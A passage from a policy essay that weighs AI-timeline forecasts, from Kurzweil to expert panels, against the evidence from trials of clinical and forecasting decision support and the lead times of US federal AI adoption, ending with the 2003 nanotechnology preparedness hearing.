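Kurzweil's defenders say he correctly predicts which technologies will arrive but gets the dates wrong. Some of his misses fit this description. Real-time captions and machine translation in ordinary conversation became practical only around 2020. A commenter on the LessWrong results thought his software predictions had held up much better than those about hardware and biology. Other predictions were wrong about the method. For example, he expected carbon nanotube circuits to be common by 2019, but chips are still made of silicon.

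The timing defence has two simple versions. In the first, everything arrives ten years late, and in the second, everything takes twice as long as he said. Both give 2019 for the 2009 predictions, which were made ten years ahead. The 2019 predictions should be mostly true in 2029 on the first version and in 2039 on the second. But a rising score won't be enough to vindicate him, because most of his statements stay true once they become true, so his score will tend to improve however long the delay.

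A forecast that gets the timing wrong can harm an institution as much as one that gets the direction wrong. If a ministry that needs six years to prepare trusted a forecast whose date was ten years too early, it would be ready on that date and then wait a decade while its trained staff left and its rules went out of date.

### Sixty years of dates for human-level AI

Many people besides Kurzweil have predicted when machines would match human thinking. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We’re Predicting AI—or Failing To*, studied 95 such predictions made since 1950. Armstrong reduced each one to a single year, using the midpoint when the author gave a range.

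The experts often contradicted each other by fifty years or more. Of their 62 predictions, 21 (34%) put human-level AI 16 to 25 years away, as did 13 of the 33 (39%) by journalists, writers and other non-experts. The 15 predictions that had already failed followed the same pattern. Armstrong and Sotala also tested the joking claim that people expect AI just in time to save them from death. They found little support for it, because only 12 of 55 predictions fell within five years of the predictor's expected death.

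Armstrong and Sotala had expected bad results, because experts judge well when they repeat a task often and soon learn whether they were right. Someone who predicts when the first human-level AI will arrive does so once or twice and may wait decades for the answer. Armstrong and Sotala also distinguish grind, which needs only work and money and can be forecast fairly well, from insight, which needs a new idea. They give a proof of the Riemann hypothesis as an example of insight. None had been found when they wrote, and mathematicians hardly tried to predict when one would be.

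Credentials were also a poor guide to accuracy. The leading computer scientists who proposed the 1956 Dartmouth conference thought that ten people could make a significant advance in one summer on problems such as using language and forming abstractions. Armstrong and his co-authors consider this the most credible forecast of its day, but it was badly wrong. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, an outsider, correctly predicted in 1965 that the optimism would fade, but he was too pessimistic when he said that nothing could be done directly towards building intelligent machines.

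### Recent forecasts that were too slow

In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, forecasters underestimated AI progress, as Dreyfus had. On the Olympiad question and three standard benchmarks, experts gave the actual results an average probability of 24.6%, and superforecasters gave them 9.7%.

The same people were too optimistic about green technology, so they did not underestimate technological progress in general. The superforecasters' median forecast for the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $4.50 a kilogram, and the experts' was $3.50. The actual cost was $7.50.

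Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of AI forecasts, including his own. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most, and AI experts also underestimated it. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd estimates that what they promised in six months tended to arrive in six to eighteen.

| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
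|---|---|---|
| AI solves a famous open mathematics problem | About 2054 (AI researchers, December 2024) | September 2026 (Todd's judgment) |
| Score on FrontierMath, a hard mathematics test, end of 2026 | 32% (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI help, end of 2025 | 4% (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
| OpenAI and Anthropic's combined annualised revenue, end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
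| Largest AI company's annualised revenue, September 2026 | $38 billion (the AI 2027 scenario) | About $65 billion |

The first row has the largest error. The median researcher expected AI to take nearly thirty years to solve something like a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven that each carry a million-dollar prize. In Todd's judgment, AI solved one in September 2026, less than two years after the survey, and by October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems. He had put the chance of a solution by the end of 2027 at 7%, which gives a Brier score of 0.86.

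He gives two reasons for his misses. In early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster trend that began in 2024 would last, so he often guessed halfway between the old pace and the new. He also misread benchmark scores, where going from 2% to 4% is about as large a step as going from 10% to 20%.

Todd's list may exaggerate how bad forecasters are. Most of the misses share a cause, the faster trend, so they amount to only a few independent observations. Todd's median forecast of $225 billion for the revenue of the leading AI companies at the end of 2026 may instead prove too high. Most forecasters also correctly expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now.

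Even a large forecasting error can depend on a few test questions. Late in 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel to forecast AI's best score on a test of hard programming problems. The median expert forecast was 14% for 2026 and 33% for the end of 2030. According to the Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed. A reader pointed out that this meant five problems out of fifteen, so each problem was worth almost seven percentage points.

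### The medians of 2050 and 2047

That panel, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, regularly surveys AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. Its members take some care, spending a median of 44 minutes on each of the first three surveys, according to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025). In spring 2026 the Institute asked them about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defined as a commercially available system that can outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour.

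Panellists first gave the probability that, before 2100, more than half the panel would agree that such a system exists, and then the year they expected this, assuming it happens. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median probability was 80% for both experts and superforecasters. The median year was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters. Experts gave a 25% chance of it happening by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065, if it happens at all.

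Without that assumption, the dates are later. An 80% chance overall means that the experts reach even odds when the conditional probability is 62.5%. A straight line between their 2050 and 2065 figures puts that at about 2057. The question is also about what the panel will agree on, which could lag behind the technology. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* has already needed a correction because of confusion over this kind of question.

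A ministry should not read 2050 as the date for advanced decision support, because the AGI definition covers every non-physical occupation and requires a system both to do the work and to advise on it. A system could match expert advisers on tax, health and transport and still fail the definition because it could not run a law firm's cases from start to finish.

There are also reasons to suspect that these medians are too late. They lie 24 and 21 years ahead, within the range that Armstrong and Sotala found was common among failed predictions. The panel's short-range forecasts in the same survey also soon looked slow. On METR's measure of the longest programming tasks that AI completes 80% of the time, the median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of 2026. METR reported 3.1 hours on 8 May, before the survey had closed. The experts gave even odds of reaching eight hours by 2030. Even if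 the measure doubles only every seven months, the slower of the two rates that METR's data have shown, it will reach eight hours in early 2027.

### Kurzweil's date of 2029

Kurzweil has long predicted that by 2029 a computer will pass the Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell from a typed conversation whether the other party is a machine. He treats passing as the sign of human-level AI. The forecast has three years left, and whether it comes true may depend on the test's rules. Fooling an untrained judge for five minutes is far easier than fooling a panel that knows the machine's weaknesses for several hours, and neither result would show that the machine can do a professional's job.

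Other forecasts for the same period vary widely. In the 2022 tournament, experts gave a 9% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that AGI exists, and superforecasters gave 1%. The 2026 panel's figures imply roughly a 20% chance of AGI by 2039, under the panel's own very demanding definition. But Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes a survey in which half of 421 respondents expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. Most respondents were early in their careers, and they found the survey through a newsletter and social media posts about AI, so they are hardly representative of the field.

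Some well-known forecasters have also changed their forecasts repeatedly. According to FutureSearch, Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, who worked on the AI 2027 scenario, postponed their dates for AGI during 2025, then moved them earlier in early 2026. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved them slightly earlier still.

Kurzweil's date therefore looks bold but no longer eccentric. His record from 1999 should count for little, because anyone judging the forecast now can look at current AI systems.

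### Is capability easier to foresee than adoption?

A popular explanation for all these errors is that forecasters can predict what machines will be able to do but not how quickly people will use them. Hanania argues in *AI Is Looking More and More Like a Normal Technology* that those who predicted rapid improvement in AI were clearly right, but that the economic transformation many expected with it has yet to appear.

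In a well-known 2016 forecast, the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton predicted that computers would replace radiologists within about five years. Townhall's *The 'Godfather of AI' Was Wrong About What AI Would Do* (2026), an opinion piece against AI regulation, quotes his explanation of why they didn't. He says that cheaper readings led hospitals to do more scans, and that he had based his idea of the profession on a former student who disliked people and only interpreted scans. Hinton also says that about a hundred AI systems for reading scans now have federal approval, so his forecast was more accurate about the technology than about the job.

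Two of Kurzweil's predictions for 2019 show the difference between capability and adoption even more clearly. He expected most teaching and most meetings to be remote. The judges could not credit him with either in 2019, but by the middle of 2020 both seemed to have come true. The software had been good enough for years, and people started using it because of the pandemic.

The survey that Epoch AI analysed is a direct test, because the same people forecast both capability and its effects for the end of 2025.

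| Measure | At the time of the forecast | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Machine-learning research problems (human experts = 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| Software repairs | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Everyday computer tasks | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybersecurity contests | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Combined annualised revenue of three AI companies | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
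| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

The forecasts of capability were more accurate than those of use, which fits the explanation. But the explanation also implies that forecasters would overestimate use, and their largest error about use was an underestimate. Customers spent almost twice as much on AI as the forecasters expected. An outdated starting figure explains some of this error. Revenue was actually about $6.4 billion at the end of 2024, but even tripling that figure, the fastest growth many respondents assumed, gives only $19 billion.

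Some forecasters also find capability hard to predict. The superforecasters of 2022 gave the benchmark results less than a 10% chance, while the self-selected enthusiasts in the later survey came close on most of them. The enthusiasts forecast only a year ahead, and many extended existing trends.

Forecasters seem to make their biggest mistakes in judging how many other things have to change before a capability has its expected effect. A company can buy a subscription in an afternoon, so revenue can exceed the forecasts. Replacing radiologists, by contrast, would require changes throughout a hospital. A ministry could start using AI advice earlier or later than forecast, because officials may begin consulting a chatbot long before anyone plans for it, while the official system is still waiting for approval.

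### How far a track record should move an estimate

Suppose a decision-maker at first trusts the experts and the superforecasters in the 2022 tournament equally. On the four AI questions, the experts gave the actual results 2.2 to 3.7 times the probability that the superforecasters did. As a rough calculation, if the questions were independent, these ratios would multiply to about 65, and the decision-maker should stop listening to superforecasters about AI benchmarks.

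The four results are not independent, because they all came from the same rapid improvement in AI models. Counting them as a single result with the average ratio of 2.8 raises the weight on the experts' forecasts from 50% to 74%. If the experts give advanced decision support a 40% chance within ten years and the superforecasters give it 20%, the combined estimate rises from 30% to about 35%.

Even that may be too much for a date decades away. Across all 38 questions the Institute could score, the two groups were almost equally accurate, and people's accuracy had no clear relation to their views about risks up to 2100. Individual forecasters were also no more accurate than two simple rules, one assuming that nothing would change and the other that the current trend would continue. The median of all their forecasts was much more accurate than a typical individual's, but it was still no more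 accurate than assuming the trend would continue.

For forecasts of AI capability over the next year or two, the recent trend is a better starting point than any forecaster's reputation. For dates ten or more years away, past errors give more reason to widen the range than to move its middle, because they go in both directions. The lifelike virtual meetings Kurzweil predicted are already at least seven years late, while the mathematics result, as Todd dates it, came about 28 years early.

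## Estimating what decision support delivers and how long adoption takes

An institution that knew when advanced decision-support systems would arrive would still need to know how much they would improve its decisions and how long it would take to use them well. Medicine has the best evidence on the benefits, because researchers have run well over a hundred controlled trials comparing clinicians with and without computer advice.

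### Reminders on the screen

*Computerised clinical decision support systems and absolute improvements in care* (Kwan, Lo and colleagues, 2020) pooled 122 trials covering 1.2 million patients and 10,790 clinicians. Most of the trials tested simple prompts inside electronic patient records, such as drug allergy warnings. On average, the systems raised the share of patients who received the recommended care by 5.8 percentage points (95% confidence interval 4.0 to 7.6).

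Patients' health improved much less. Thirty of the trials also counted how many patients reached a clinical goal, such as a target blood pressure, and the median gain was 0.3 points. Sarkar's accompanying editorial called the performance of these systems "disappointing". An older review, *Computerized clinical decision support systems for chronic disease management*, found a similar gap in trials published up to January 2010. Care improved in 25 of the 48 trials that measured it, but patients' condition improved in only 11 of 36.

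Gains varied widely across trials. In the most successful quarter, recommended care rose by 10 to 62 points. Systems did about 5 points better if clinicians had to give a reason for rejecting the advice, and about 4 points better if they could carry it out within the system. Smaller trials reported larger gains, but these may be overstated because small trials with unimpressive results often go unpublished. Kwan and colleagues could not explain most of the variation, so an agency can't tell in advance whether its own system will work well.

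Many clinicians also ignore the systems. Kouri, Yamada and colleagues (2022), in *Do providers use computerized clinical decision support systems?*, looked for trials that recorded how much clinicians used them. Average use was 34.2%, according to Healthcare Economist's *How often do clinicians use computerized clinical decision support systems?*, and only 12.4% of otherwise suitable studies had reported a figure. If a third of the possible use produces a gain of 5.8 points, full use might produce about 17. This is a rough guess because the two reviews cover different trials and keen users may benefit more than reluctant ones. But it suggests that low use is a large part of why the gains have been disappointing.

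### A language model in Kenyan clinics

Those older systems followed fixed rules. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of a language model, OpenAI's GPT-4o, in 16 clinics in and around Nairobi, where clinical officers with a three-year diploma treat most patients. The researchers randomly assigned 103 officers to work with or without the model. As an officer typed notes, the model checked the record and showed a green, yellow or red signal with its advice, which the officer could ignore. Research assistants who did not know which officers had the model telephoned the patients after 3 and 14 days.

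Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the other group. Failure included coming back with the same symptoms, needing emergency care or receiving the wrong prescription. After adjustment for differences between clinics and between officers, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI, but the confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher, so the trial did not establish a benefit. It had enough patients to detect a halving of failures but could easily have missed a smaller effect. The researchers estimate that a trial to measure the effect on deaths and hospital admissions would need more than 100,000 patients.

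As with the older systems, the records showed better care, but there was no measurable change in patients' health. When doctors reviewed 2,000 of the records, the odds that they found the treatment plan appropriate were 71% higher in the AI group. Spending on antibiotics fell by about 15 cents per patient, and running the model cost 4 cents. The clinics already audited their staff regularly, which left less room for improvement, and GPT-4o was well behind the best models by the time the results came out.

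The officers often handled the advice badly. A panel of doctors examined 1,000 cases in which the model raised a red alert, and judged its advice definitely or mostly safe and appropriate in 92% of them. The officers followed it fully in 20% of cases, partly in 57% and not at all in 23%. The panel considered 72% of these choices unjustified.

Clinicians also made the opposite mistake of relying on the system too much. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* covers 1,469 records from an earlier version used in 16 Kenyan clinics in 2024. The model's advice agreed with local guidelines in 99% of cases, but doctors found actively harmful recommendations in 115 records, and 67 of those recommendations ended up in the final notes. Decision support relies on people to catch such errors, and here they missed more than half. In 118 other records, the model's advice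 led clinicians to remove a risk that their own notes had contained. The model therefore seems to have prevented more harm than it caused, although these counts don't measure how serious each case was.

### Microsoft's simulated patients

AI does far better in tests that leave out the clinician's response. In Microsoft's MAI-DxO, AI models play several doctors, one asking questions, another ordering tests and a third challenging the others' conclusions. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025) describes its test, which turns a written case into a consultation. The doctor or AI starts with a short description, chooses questions and tests, and decides when to give a diagnosis. A separate language model, the gatekeeper, has the patient's file and reveals only the information requested.

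Microsoft published new results in *Science* in October 2026. IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Claims Its New Medical AI Diagnostic Orchestrator Is Better at Diagnosing* gives the scores.

| Cases | Number | MAI-DxO | Generalist physicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* | 304 | 83.2% | 36.1% |
| Emergency patients admitted to hospital | 325 | 80.3% | 46.8% |

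The AI also chose tests that would have cost a third to a half as much. The physicians could consult reference materials, which makes the comparison fairer than if they had relied on memory alone. But Punto Informatico's *Microsoft sviluppa una Superintelligenza medica* points out that each physician worked alone on cases that would normally go to specialists or whole teams. The study therefore shows how much AI could help a generalist who has a hard case and no specialist to ask, but it does not show that AI outperforms specialists on such cases.

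The emergency cases are more typical, but their answer key is less reliable. According to Libnanews' *Medical Diagnosis*, clinicians reviewed 71 of the records and corrected the official diagnosis in 13 (18%). If the remaining records have the same error rate, a perfect diagnostician would score about 82%. A score of 80% could then mean the AI is close to perfect, or it sometimes reproduces the hospital's mistakes. The gatekeeper could also make up an answer when the file had none. Nobody measured whether patients would have recovered sooner, though Microsoft plans a study with patients at a Boston hospital.

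The same model's accuracy can also vary with how it is set up. Punto Informatico reports that GPT-5.5 diagnosed 72% of the hard cases by itself and almost 87% within MAI-DxO. The older GPT-5, with only a short prompt, diagnosed 79%. An institution that tested GPT-5 and then upgraded to GPT-5.5 could have lost seven points of accuracy without noticing, so it needs to retest the whole system after every change.

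AI's lead is smaller in other comparisons. Semafor's *AI outperforms doctors in ER diagnoses* (2026) describes a test in which an OpenAI model got the diagnosis right or nearly right in 67% of emergency cases, compared with 55% for physicians. AI's advantage across these tests therefore ranges from 12 to 47 percentage points, depending on the cases and on what counts as correct.

### AI against expert forecasters

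Forecasting is closer to a ministry's work than diagnosis is. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems had become statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters on the institute's continually updated set of questions. This means the data could not establish a difference, though one may exist. The best system, from the company Cassi AI, splits each question into smaller ones, searches for recent news and combines several models' forecasts.

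Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions, objected in *Not So Fast* that the human forecasts dated from 2024 and came from people working mostly alone, although superforecasters do better in teams. Many of the questions also had answers in standard databases, unlike the questions its clients ask. Some AI systems may also simply be copying betting markets, since GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices it was given.

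Good Judgment also cites a *Financial Times* test of how well an AI could forecast the US central bank's interest-rate decisions. The AI matched the market but relied heavily on market prices, and the newspaper concluded that the AI "does not yet possess the judgment to see where the market errs". Good Judgment says its own forecasters have consistently beaten the market on these decisions. Such an AI would be of little use to a government on questions that nobody bets on, such as the effects of an unannounced bill.

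Contests with current human competitors avoid the problem of old forecasts. An AI won the quarterly Metaculus Cup for the first time in September 2026, and others came second and fifth, according to the Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives the most direct comparison, between a team of ten professional forecasters and a team of the ten best AI systems on the same questions. The professionals' lead fell from 20 points per question in the second quarter of 2025 to 1.25 in spring 2026 and 0.26 that summer, and the last figure is far too small to distinguish from luck. However, four of the ten professionals still outscored every individual AI system, and a team of all 274 systems trailed the professionals by 12 points. A buyer who chose an average product would get much worse advice than these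 top results suggest.

So far, this agrees with Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained teams at forecasting geopolitical events. Matching them could still be very useful, because AI is much faster. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines*, whose author works with an AI forecasting company, says that a model can do a week of human research in half an hour. A ministry could ask for forecasts on hundreds of questions that it would never have paid a team of experts to study. The essay also warns that the models are sometimes overconfident and misapply probability, and that working out how to use a forecast may be harder than producing an accurate one.

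### From correct advice to better decisions

A simple calculation shows why a big lead on tests can shrink so much in practice. Let *a* be the chance that people adopt the system's answer when it is right and they were wrong. Let *b* be the chance that they adopt it when it is wrong and they were right. Then

gain in accuracy = a × P(system right, person wrong) − b × P(system wrong, person right)

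If the AI and the physicians make mistakes independently on Microsoft's emergency cases, the two probabilities are about 43% and 9%. The table combines them with different ways of handling the advice.

| How people respond | a | b | Gain in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept only correct advice | 100% | 0% | 42.7 points |
| Accept everything | 100% | 100% | 33.5 points |
| Accept most correct advice | 77% | 58% | 27.5 points |
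| Accept little correct advice | 20% | 58% | 3.2 points |

The last two rows use rough values from the Kenyan studies. Officers followed red alerts fully in 20% of cases and at least partly in 77%, and 58% of the harmful recommendations reached the final notes. These figures come from different clinicians and tasks, so the results are only an illustration, but they show how much the gain depends on users. In the last row, raising the system's accuracy from 80% to 90% would increase the gain from 3.2 points to 6.9. Persuading users to accept half of its correct advice would instead increase the gain to 16 points.

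Agencies that decide thousands of similar cases, such as benefit claims or safety inspections, can probably learn the most from the medical evidence. They can give the system to a randomly chosen group of staff, then compare both groups' decisions with later audits or appeals. Federal agencies already use AI for this kind of work. Brookings found that 52% of the Social Security Administration's listed AI uses support public services and benefits processing.

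Court cases differ more from the medical tests. A judge has a file, as the gatekeeper does, but the parties dispute what is in it, and an appeal court usually has no independent way of finding out what happened. The judge also has to give reasons that the losing side can challenge, so even a correct verdict needs a reliable explanation.

Designing a new policy in a ministry is even less like a diagnostic test. The ministry has no correct answer to check against and makes only a few such decisions, and people disagree partly about what the policy should achieve. Improvements in research and forecasting should still help, but a diagnostic score is weak evidence of how good the final recommendation will be.

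Until an agency has run its own trial, it can reasonably plan for staff to do what the rules or guidelines recommend 5 to 10 percentage points more often in routine decisions. That range allows for systems somewhat better than the old reminders. The effect on the public could be much smaller. For major policy choices, there is too little evidence to justify any figure.

### Invention, products and adoption

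Benefits also depend on when people start using a system. Jotwell uses lawyers to illustrate Narayanan and Kapoor's distinction between invention, products and adoption. A developer creates a better language model, another company builds a legal research tool with it, and somebody has to persuade law firms to use the tool. Narayanan adds in his slides, *AI as Normal Technology*, that tests of a model don't show whether a product built on it is useful.

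Narayanan and Kapoor's main historical example in *AI as Normal Technology* is electricity, which they say took factories about 40 years to gain much productivity from. Replacing a steam engine with an electric motor achieved little until owners rearranged their buildings and retrained their workers. O'Reilly draws the general lesson that economic, social and infrastructure factors govern the speed of adoption, and hence of technological change.

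Prospect describes two of their more recent cases. Hospital software for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, often failed in real use. Self-driving cars took far longer than developers expected because roads produce so many unusual situations. Unlike the delay in the factories, these delays occurred because the products were not good enough yet. An institution can't remove that kind of delay by preparing, but it can start to reorganise its work and train its staff.

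The electrification of one industry is also weak evidence for a 40-year estimate. Most offices already have the computers and networks that AI needs, whereas factories needed new wiring and machines to use electricity. Funding can also speed up adoption. Kwan and colleagues note that fewer than 10% of American hospitals had electronic records in 2008, but 75% had at least a basic system by 2015, after the government offered financial incentives.

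*AI is Not Normal Technology* argues that Narayanan and Kapoor move too quickly from "the effects will be gradual" to "AI resembles earlier technologies". A slow transformation can still be different in kind from anything before it. That is a fair criticism of the label "normal", but it does not show that adoption will be fast, and lead time depends on the speed of adoption.

Unlike the electric motor, AI can help its users reorganize their work by drafting new procedures, tidying data and tutoring staff. If it does this well, the slow final stage of adoption could shorten. Officials would still have to check the work and answer for it, and some delays, such as annual budgets and legal consultation periods, do not depend on how much work anyone can do.

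### The US government in 2025 and 2026

In April 2025, Vaintrob gathered evidence that the US federal government was behind private companies in adopting AI. Private-sector job advertisements were four times as likely as public-sector ones to involve AI, and the difference was growing. Public-sector professionals reported using AI less than most Americans did. The Defense Department accounted for 70% to 90% of federal AI contracts, so civilian agencies were further behind than the government as a whole. Vaintrob expected the gap to widen because organisations that use AI successfully gain money and experience that make the next use easier. But she said a plateau in AI progress, or making adoption a top national priority, could prevent this.

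A year later, Brookings found that civilian agencies had listed 710 uses of AI in 2023, about 2,130 in 2024 and more than 3,600 in 2025. Growth was almost linear, with about 1,420 uses added in the first year and 1,470 in the second. The number of agencies reporting any use rose from 21 to 41. Large agencies averaged 211 uses in 2025, while small ones averaged five.

These lists are a poor measure of how much AI has changed the government's work. Agencies report on themselves, the instructions changed during the period, and some agencies listed ordinary statistical software as AI. Nearly 60% of the uses with known status were still pilots or had not started. Brookings could match only about 1,000 of the 2025 entries by name to entries from the year before, and many of the rest may be new, so this share does not necessarily mean that pilots take a long time.

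AI staffing improved and then got worse. Job advertisements that mentioned AI skills rose from 184 in 2021 to 318 in 2024, when they made up about 8% of the government's technical vacancies. Since the start of 2025, agencies have advertised only 160 full-time jobs that explicitly require AI expertise, and the government has dismissed some of its recently hired technical staff. Contractors help with 72% of the AI uses that have gone into full operation, so agencies need people who can judge a contractor's product. More than 85% of the high-impact uses in operation lack some of the risk information that the rules require.

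Brookings has no matching count for companies, so its figures cannot show whether the gap has narrowed. The government is clearly adopting AI faster than in 2023, but companies may have sped up just as much.

### A sample lead time

Brookings gives firm durations for only two of the steps in a federal purchase. Agencies start preparing a budget about 18 months before the fiscal year begins. Approval under the Paperwork Reduction Act, which an agency may need before collecting feedback from the public, takes six to nine months.

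Suppose a civilian agency wants a new system to advise its inspectors. Agencies start preparing each budget in April, 18 months before the financial year begins in October. If the agency decides in March 2027 to buy the system, it can have the money in October 2028, 19 months later. If it decides in May 2027, it has missed that budget and must wait 29 months, until October 2029. Budgeting alone therefore takes 18 to 30 months, if Congress approves the money on time.

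The table also includes assumptions for the other steps. The hiring figure comes from a federal recruitment drive that began in October 2023 and was expected to bring in about 250 recruits by summer 2024.

| Step | Months | When | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budget | 18–30 | First | Documented start, plus the wait for the annual cycle |
| Legal authority | 6–12 | During budgeting | Assumed |
| Data | 12–24 | During budgeting | Assumed |
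| Hiring specialists | About 9 | During budgeting | Planned timing of the 2023 drive |
| Purchasing | 6–12 | After the budget | Assumed |
| Approval to collect public feedback | 6–9 | During purchasing | Documented |
| Security approval | 6–12 | After purchasing | Assumed |
| Staff training and a pilot | 6–12 | After security approval | Assumed |
| Changed procedures | 6–12 | After the pilot | Assumed |

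The total includes only the budget and the four steps that must follow it: purchasing, security approval, training and changed procedures. Together they take 42 to 78 months (3.5 to 6.5 years). Only about two-fifths of that time is based on documented rules and the rest is assumed, so an agency should replace the assumptions with records of its own recent purchases. If the agency needs a new law before it can use the system, any upper limit would be unreliable.

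An agency can adopt a system much faster if the government has already bought and approved it. Brookings mentions USAi, a shared platform where agencies can try AI tools. Training, a pilot and new procedures would then take one to two years on the same assumptions. That may be enough for a general research assistant, but perhaps not for a system that needs confidential case files.

Large changes to a system can also trigger another security assessment. This matters more for AI than for older software, because a model that is new when the agency chooses it may be out of date before the pilot ends. Each new model brings back some of the delay, so an agency that has just adopted one system could still be slow to adopt the next.

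### What slow adoption implies

Slow adoption is a good reason to doubt forecasts of sudden economic change, but it also means that an institution has to start earlier to be ready by any given date. The case for starting early is stronger when other organisations adopt faster. Suppose a useful system becomes available in 2028, and an agency that needs five years to adopt it begins that year and is ready in 2033. If the companies it regulates need only two years, they will have better advice than the agency for three years. If they also need five, the agency still goes without the better advice until 2033 but does not fall behind them.

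An institution should compare its speed of adoption with that of the people it supervises, competes with or protects the public from. A hospital regulator may deal with organisations as cautious as itself. An agency that defends computer networks faces attackers who don't have to wait for a budget cycle or security approval, so it has a stronger reason to start preparing before better systems arrive.

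## Learning from earlier attempts to prepare ahead of a technology

An institution that prepares early has to guess what it is preparing for, and premise 5 is that the guess will be good enough. Governments made such guesses about intelligent computers in 1982, nanotechnology in 2003 and electronic health records in 2009. Enough time has passed to compare their expectations with what happened.

### The nanotechnology hearing of 2003

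On 9 April 2003 the US House Committee on Science heard four witnesses on nanotechnology, the control of matter at scales of roughly 1 to 100 nanometres (billionths of a metre). The hearing record, *The Societal Implications of Nanotechnology* (2003), contains an early version of the argument for preparing early. The members' briefing quoted a National Academy of Sciences review, which warned that accelerating technology could shorten the time from discovery to full use, leaving society less time to adjust.

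In *Testimony of Ray Kurzweil on the Societal Implications of Nanotechnology*, Kurzweil (2003) said that electronic and mechanical technologies were shrinking by a factor of 5.6 per linear dimension per decade, or halving in length about every four years. Most technology would therefore be nanotechnology by the 2020s, he said. He expected it by then to make almost any product for pennies per pound and to keep people's bodies healthy indefinitely.

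His requests were modest by comparison. The Human Genome Project had spent 3% to 5% of its budgets on ethical, legal and social questions, and he wanted a similar share for nanotechnology. He opposed any broad ban on research, thought existing safety rules were enough for the nanoparticles already on sale, and asked for more investment in defences such as antiviral drugs. But he considered it premature to develop specific defences against self-replicating nanomachines, and compared doing so to writing antivirus software before the first computer virus. Although he was the boldest forecaster present, he thus accepted part of the objection to premise 5.

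Vicki Colvin, a chemist who directed a nanotechnology centre at Rice University, asked for 5% of research money and stressed effects on health and the environment. She said sunscreens were already putting nanoscale ceramics on people's skin, and nobody knew whether that was a cause for concern. She thought makers of genetically modified food had lost the public's trust by failing to produce and share data on its effects.

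In *Science policy and the push for nanotechnology*, the political theorist Langdon Winner (2003) proposed small panels of ordinary citizens, chosen much like juries, to hear from experts and advise on policy. He objected to calling any technology inevitable because that implies the public has no say in it.

In her testimony *Molecular Manufacturing* (2003), Christine Peterson, president of the Foresight Institute, asked for unbiased physicists to review whether factories could ever assemble large objects atom by atom. The institute had studied the subject since 1986, and she cited estimates that a focused project could develop such factories in 10 to 15 years.

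### What Congress set up

Most of these requests became law within eight months. The *21st Century Nanotechnology Research and Development Act* (2003) authorised about $3.68 billion for five agencies from 2005 to 2008. It ordered a research programme on social effects, public discussions such as citizens' panels, and an American Nanotechnology Preparedness Center to identify problems and recommend ways of preventing them. It also commissioned a feasibility study of molecular self-assembly and a study of responsible development, which was to cover self-replicating machines. The concerns it listed included the use of nanotechnology to develop artificial intelligence "which exceeds human capacity".

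Congress did not reserve the 3% or 5% that the witnesses wanted, although there was already evidence that social research would struggle without protected money. In 2001 the National Science Foundation had invited proposals on social effects as part of its nanotechnology grants. It received few proposals and funded none. The Academy's reviewers blamed the design of the competition, in which social effects were one of six optional topics, social scientists competed directly with physical scientists, and no social scientists sat on the review committees.

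In 2005 the Foundation opened two centres that did much of the work Congress had described. Physics Today's *NSF centers to study societal impact of nanotechnology* reports first awards of $5 million to the University of California, Santa Barbara, and $6.2 million to Arizona State University. Arizona State later received another $6.5 million, according to ASU News' *ASU awarded $6.5M to study nanotechnology, society*.

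The Arizona centre placed social scientists in laboratories so that researchers would consider social effects while they could still change course. *Research Network Emergence* (Youtie, Shapira and colleagues, 2019) found that the centre produced more than a tenth of the academic papers on social issues in nanotechnology, drew 14% of the citations, and had co-authors in 22 countries. Two of the four evaluators were affiliated with Arizona State, and counting papers can't show whether any company or agency acted differently. However, the network did outlast its focus on nanotechnology. A society its researchers helped found to study nanoscience later changed its name to cover new technologies in general.

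*A Matter of Size* (2006), the National Research Council's feasibility study, gave neither side the answer it wanted. It agreed that molecules can assemble themselves into materials and fairly simple devices. But simple self-assembly cannot correct errors, so the chance of a flaw rises with the number of parts. If each part has a one-in-a-thousand chance of going wrong, about 37% of objects with 1,000 parts will be perfect, but only about one in 22,000 of those with 10,000 parts.

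More elaborate systems could correct errors, but the reviewers concluded that nobody could yet predict how fast, accurate or efficient they would become. They recommended funding experiments to test the theory. Their review gave Congress good reason not to plan around dates proposed by others, though it offered no date of its own.

### What arrived, and what the money bought

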